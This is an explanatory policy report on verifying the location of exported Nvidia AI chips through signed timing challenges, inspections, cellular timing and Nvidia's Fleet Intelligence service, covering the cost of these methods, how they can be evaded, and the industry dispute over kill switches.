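Recent Nvidia AI chips each contain a unique secret key, which the chip can use to sign a message and so prove its identity. Engineers call this attestation. The delay method combines attestation with the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signed challenge containing a random number, and starts a clock.
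2. The chip signs a reply containing the number and returns it at once.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was random.

If a signal takes time *t* to travel from the server to the chip and back, it covers at most *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The chip is therefore within *ct*/2 of the server.

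If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Hainan, the nearest part of China apart from some disputed reefs, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. But Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra are within 600 km, so this reply alone doesn't show that the chip is in the data centre the buyer declared, or even in the right country. Replies to other landmarks could narrow the area.

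Real signals take longer than the formula assumes. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and routers and the server's own software add delays. Each extra millisecond raises the limit by 150 km. If a chip next to the Singapore server took 15 milliseconds to reply because the network was busy, the limit would be 2,250 km, and Hainan is within that distance.

A chip in Hainan would need at least 13 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, so a faster reply rules Hainan out. A slower reply could come from a chip in either Singapore or Hainan, but the server can repeat the test, and one fast reply is enough. If a chip that used to reply in 4 milliseconds took 40 for weeks, the supplier would have a reason to ask the customer why.

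Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page, puts it at about 50 miles. Either would be accurate enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not a chip in a Singapore data centre from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

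### The trial on Nvidia's H100, and the cost

Researchers have run a basic version of the delay method on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google cloud servers, which suggests that a supplier could rent landmarks instead of building them. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald, who also mention the prototype, report how many chips it covered or how accurately it located them. The trial is evidence that the method can run on an H100, but not that it works well over thousands of busy networks.

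In their September 2026 study of methods that could be ready in about a year, Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's new software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The higher annual figure is about the price of 50 AI servers, so cost is a weak reason for a company of Nvidia's size to refuse. The delay method uses a key already in the chip, so it should not need the design changes that some critics say take two or three years. Transformer cites an estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months.

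The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. If a buyer sends servers on to China still in their boxes, landmarks will not receive replies from them from within the declared country. The supplier could treat the missing replies as a warning, but only if it had a list of the chips and a date by which each should first report.

Smugglers can also evade the check. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can only add delay, which makes the possible area larger and so looks suspicious. That is true of the speed-of-light limit itself, but whoever runs the check also has to allow for ordinary network delays, and a generous allowance leaves room for deception. Ansari argues that hardware checks should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because no design can make it impossible. A check may still stop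 a small reseller even if an intelligence agency could defeat it.

### Inspections, serial numbers and a cellular alternative

Avellar and Grunewald rate several other ways of locating chips. The table adds a cellular method that engineers at Texas A&M University proposed in November 2026.

| Method | Readiness | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping papers | Relatively established | Low | Forged papers and resale abroad |
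| Visiting the site | Established | High | Cost, and the chips may move afterwards |
| Live video of the site | Relatively established | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back | New | High | Needs a register of chips and staff to receive them |
| Measuring delay | New, with a prototype | High | Works only when the chip is connected |
| Cellular timing | Simulated only | Not rated | Needs new hardware |

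After the staged inspections alleged in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm who their hosts are, look for altered labels and test that the machines work. They suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, since labels can be false, and then having powered-on chips prove their identity with a cryptographic key. A dummy server would fail that test because it has no key.

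Attestation is less useful without a visit. A data centre can run it on its own chips and send the results to the supplier, which would confirm that the chips are genuine and working. But a genuine chip would pass in Shenzhen as easily as in Johor, so the supplier would still need a visit or a timing check to locate it.

Inspectors can check a sample of chips instead of every one. If a customer has moved a tenth of its chips, an inspector who picks 22 at random from the full list has about a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The inspector has to choose the chips, because a dishonest customer would offer only those it still has.

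Random return requests would let BIS apply the same arithmetic without a visit. BIS would name a few serial numbers and give the customer perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or consulate. Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which staff already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a fake.

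The cellular method is meant to reduce the network delay that weakens timing checks. Rajaraman and colleagues would put a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a private cell at each approved site, run by a licensed carrier rather than the chip's owner. Replies would then bypass the server's own software. The verifier can subtract a constant delay but has to allow for any variation in it. Using the speed of light in fibre, the researchers calculate that each millisecond of variation loosens the distance limit by about 100 km.

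In simulations, a low-delay type of 5G reduced the variation from about 39 milliseconds to 2.6. With it, the system rejected every false reply from 300 km away, while with ordinary 5G it did so only from 2,000 km away. About one genuine reply in a thousand would also fail, so the system would flag a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks.

These results are good, but nobody has built the design. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a single chip on an otherwise empty cell, although a real cell might serve thousands, and they have not simulated the step in which the carrier confirms which cell the chip is using. The method also cannot work for chips that suppliers have already sold, because those have no radio.

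### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool, but will now require some cloud companies to use it. A customer installs a small, free program on each server, which sends readings on power use, temperature, workload, faults and software versions to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The program cannot change how a chip works, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

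The service also checks each day that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. According to Nvidia, this works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its latest generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips that Hao Global bought, gets the health monitoring but not these attestation checks. In December 2025 Nvidia was examining options for Hopper and the generation before it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

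It is less clear how the service establishes location. Nvidia writes in its technical description that the dashboard groups servers enrolled at the same site, but does not mention timing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service does use communication delays. A timing check would test the customer's stated location, which a site name entered by the customer cannot do.

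The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gave no starting date or list of chips, and that Nvidia has not said what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

In May 2026 Dorsey argued that a mandatory requirement was missing. Nvidia has since imposed a partial one, but it is company policy, which Nvidia can relax. It also doesn't cover buyers inside the United States, such as Hao Global, or any foreign buyer that can pass as something other than a cloud company.

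Rajaraman and colleagues object that the program runs under the operator's control, so the operator can disable or remove it. Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* confirms that the dashboard shows only servers the customer has enrolled. A customer that diverts 50 of its 200 servers could avoid enrolling those 50. Nvidia could catch this by comparing enrolments with its server makers' sales records, which it would have to request.

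Honest buyers may be willing to cooperate. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia. The executive worried that the new licence rule would slow sales to customers who had already passed screening, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval. If BIS made tracking a condition of some licences, a buyer would get chips by accepting it.

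### The dispute over back doors

In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch lets someone turn a system off remotely, and a back door is a hidden way into it. Chinese authorities had recently questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in part because of the tracking bill in Congress. Transformer says Nvidia treats back doors and tracking as the same problem, since foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy from someone else. Two industry groups also called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of whether they were technically feasible.

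The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act requires nothing that would hinder a chip's operation, and quotes a clause that names kill switches. It argues that a delay check is not a back door, because the owner can see and control the software, and that the check reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. Power readings, which operators already collect, could reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location does. Sites with no outside connection could use another kind of proof the bill allows, such as an audit.

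The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts told Reuters location checks need not compromise a chip's security. Nvidia's own product supports such checks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, if Nvidia found one of its chips in China through the service, it could not switch the chip off, but it could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there.

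These replies mostly answer the security objection to the delay method, but they are less convincing on customers' trust. The Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but the June 2026 text of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location. A foreign government might dislike that even if it was satisfied that the chips had no back door.

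The two aims also conflict. Software that the owner fully controls is hard to call a back door, but a smuggler can remove it. The cellular design takes that control away by letting the chip compute only while it holds a short-lived permit, which it renews by passing location checks. That would make evasion harder, but it is close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes.

### From an alert to a red flag

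Suppose a designer learns that 50 of a customer's 200 servers have stopped reporting. The servers may be under repair, but the designer would have a red flag to resolve before supplying the customer again, and BIS could use the designer's records to show when the alert arrived. The alert would not make the original sale illegal, because the designer did not have this information when it shipped the order.

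The tracking records could change a designer's decision on the next order. In the earlier example, a designer that ships $100 million of servers to a buyer certain to divert them has an expected loss of $6 million, while refusing the order would lose it $60 million. If the records raised the chance of tracing the diversion and the chance of liability each to 90%, the expected loss from shipping would be $243 million, and the designer would refuse.

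The designer could keep its old advantage by making sure that none of its staff receive the alert. With Fleet Intelligence, customers verify their own chips, and a customer that has diverted some has no reason to report it. BIS's warning against self-blinding would probably apply to a supplier that switched off existing alerts, but not to one that never set them up. A supplier that profits from not knowing about diversion therefore has a reason not to build a good tracking system unless the law requires it to build one and to report missing chips, as the March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would have done.

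Nvidia would find it harder to claim ignorance about enrolled servers, because their readings already go to a service it manages. It could still say that no employee was assigned to look for missing ones. Even if an employee did look and Nvidia stopped selling to the customer, the customer could keep buying from server makers and resellers, as Megaspeed reportedly did, unless those companies also knew.
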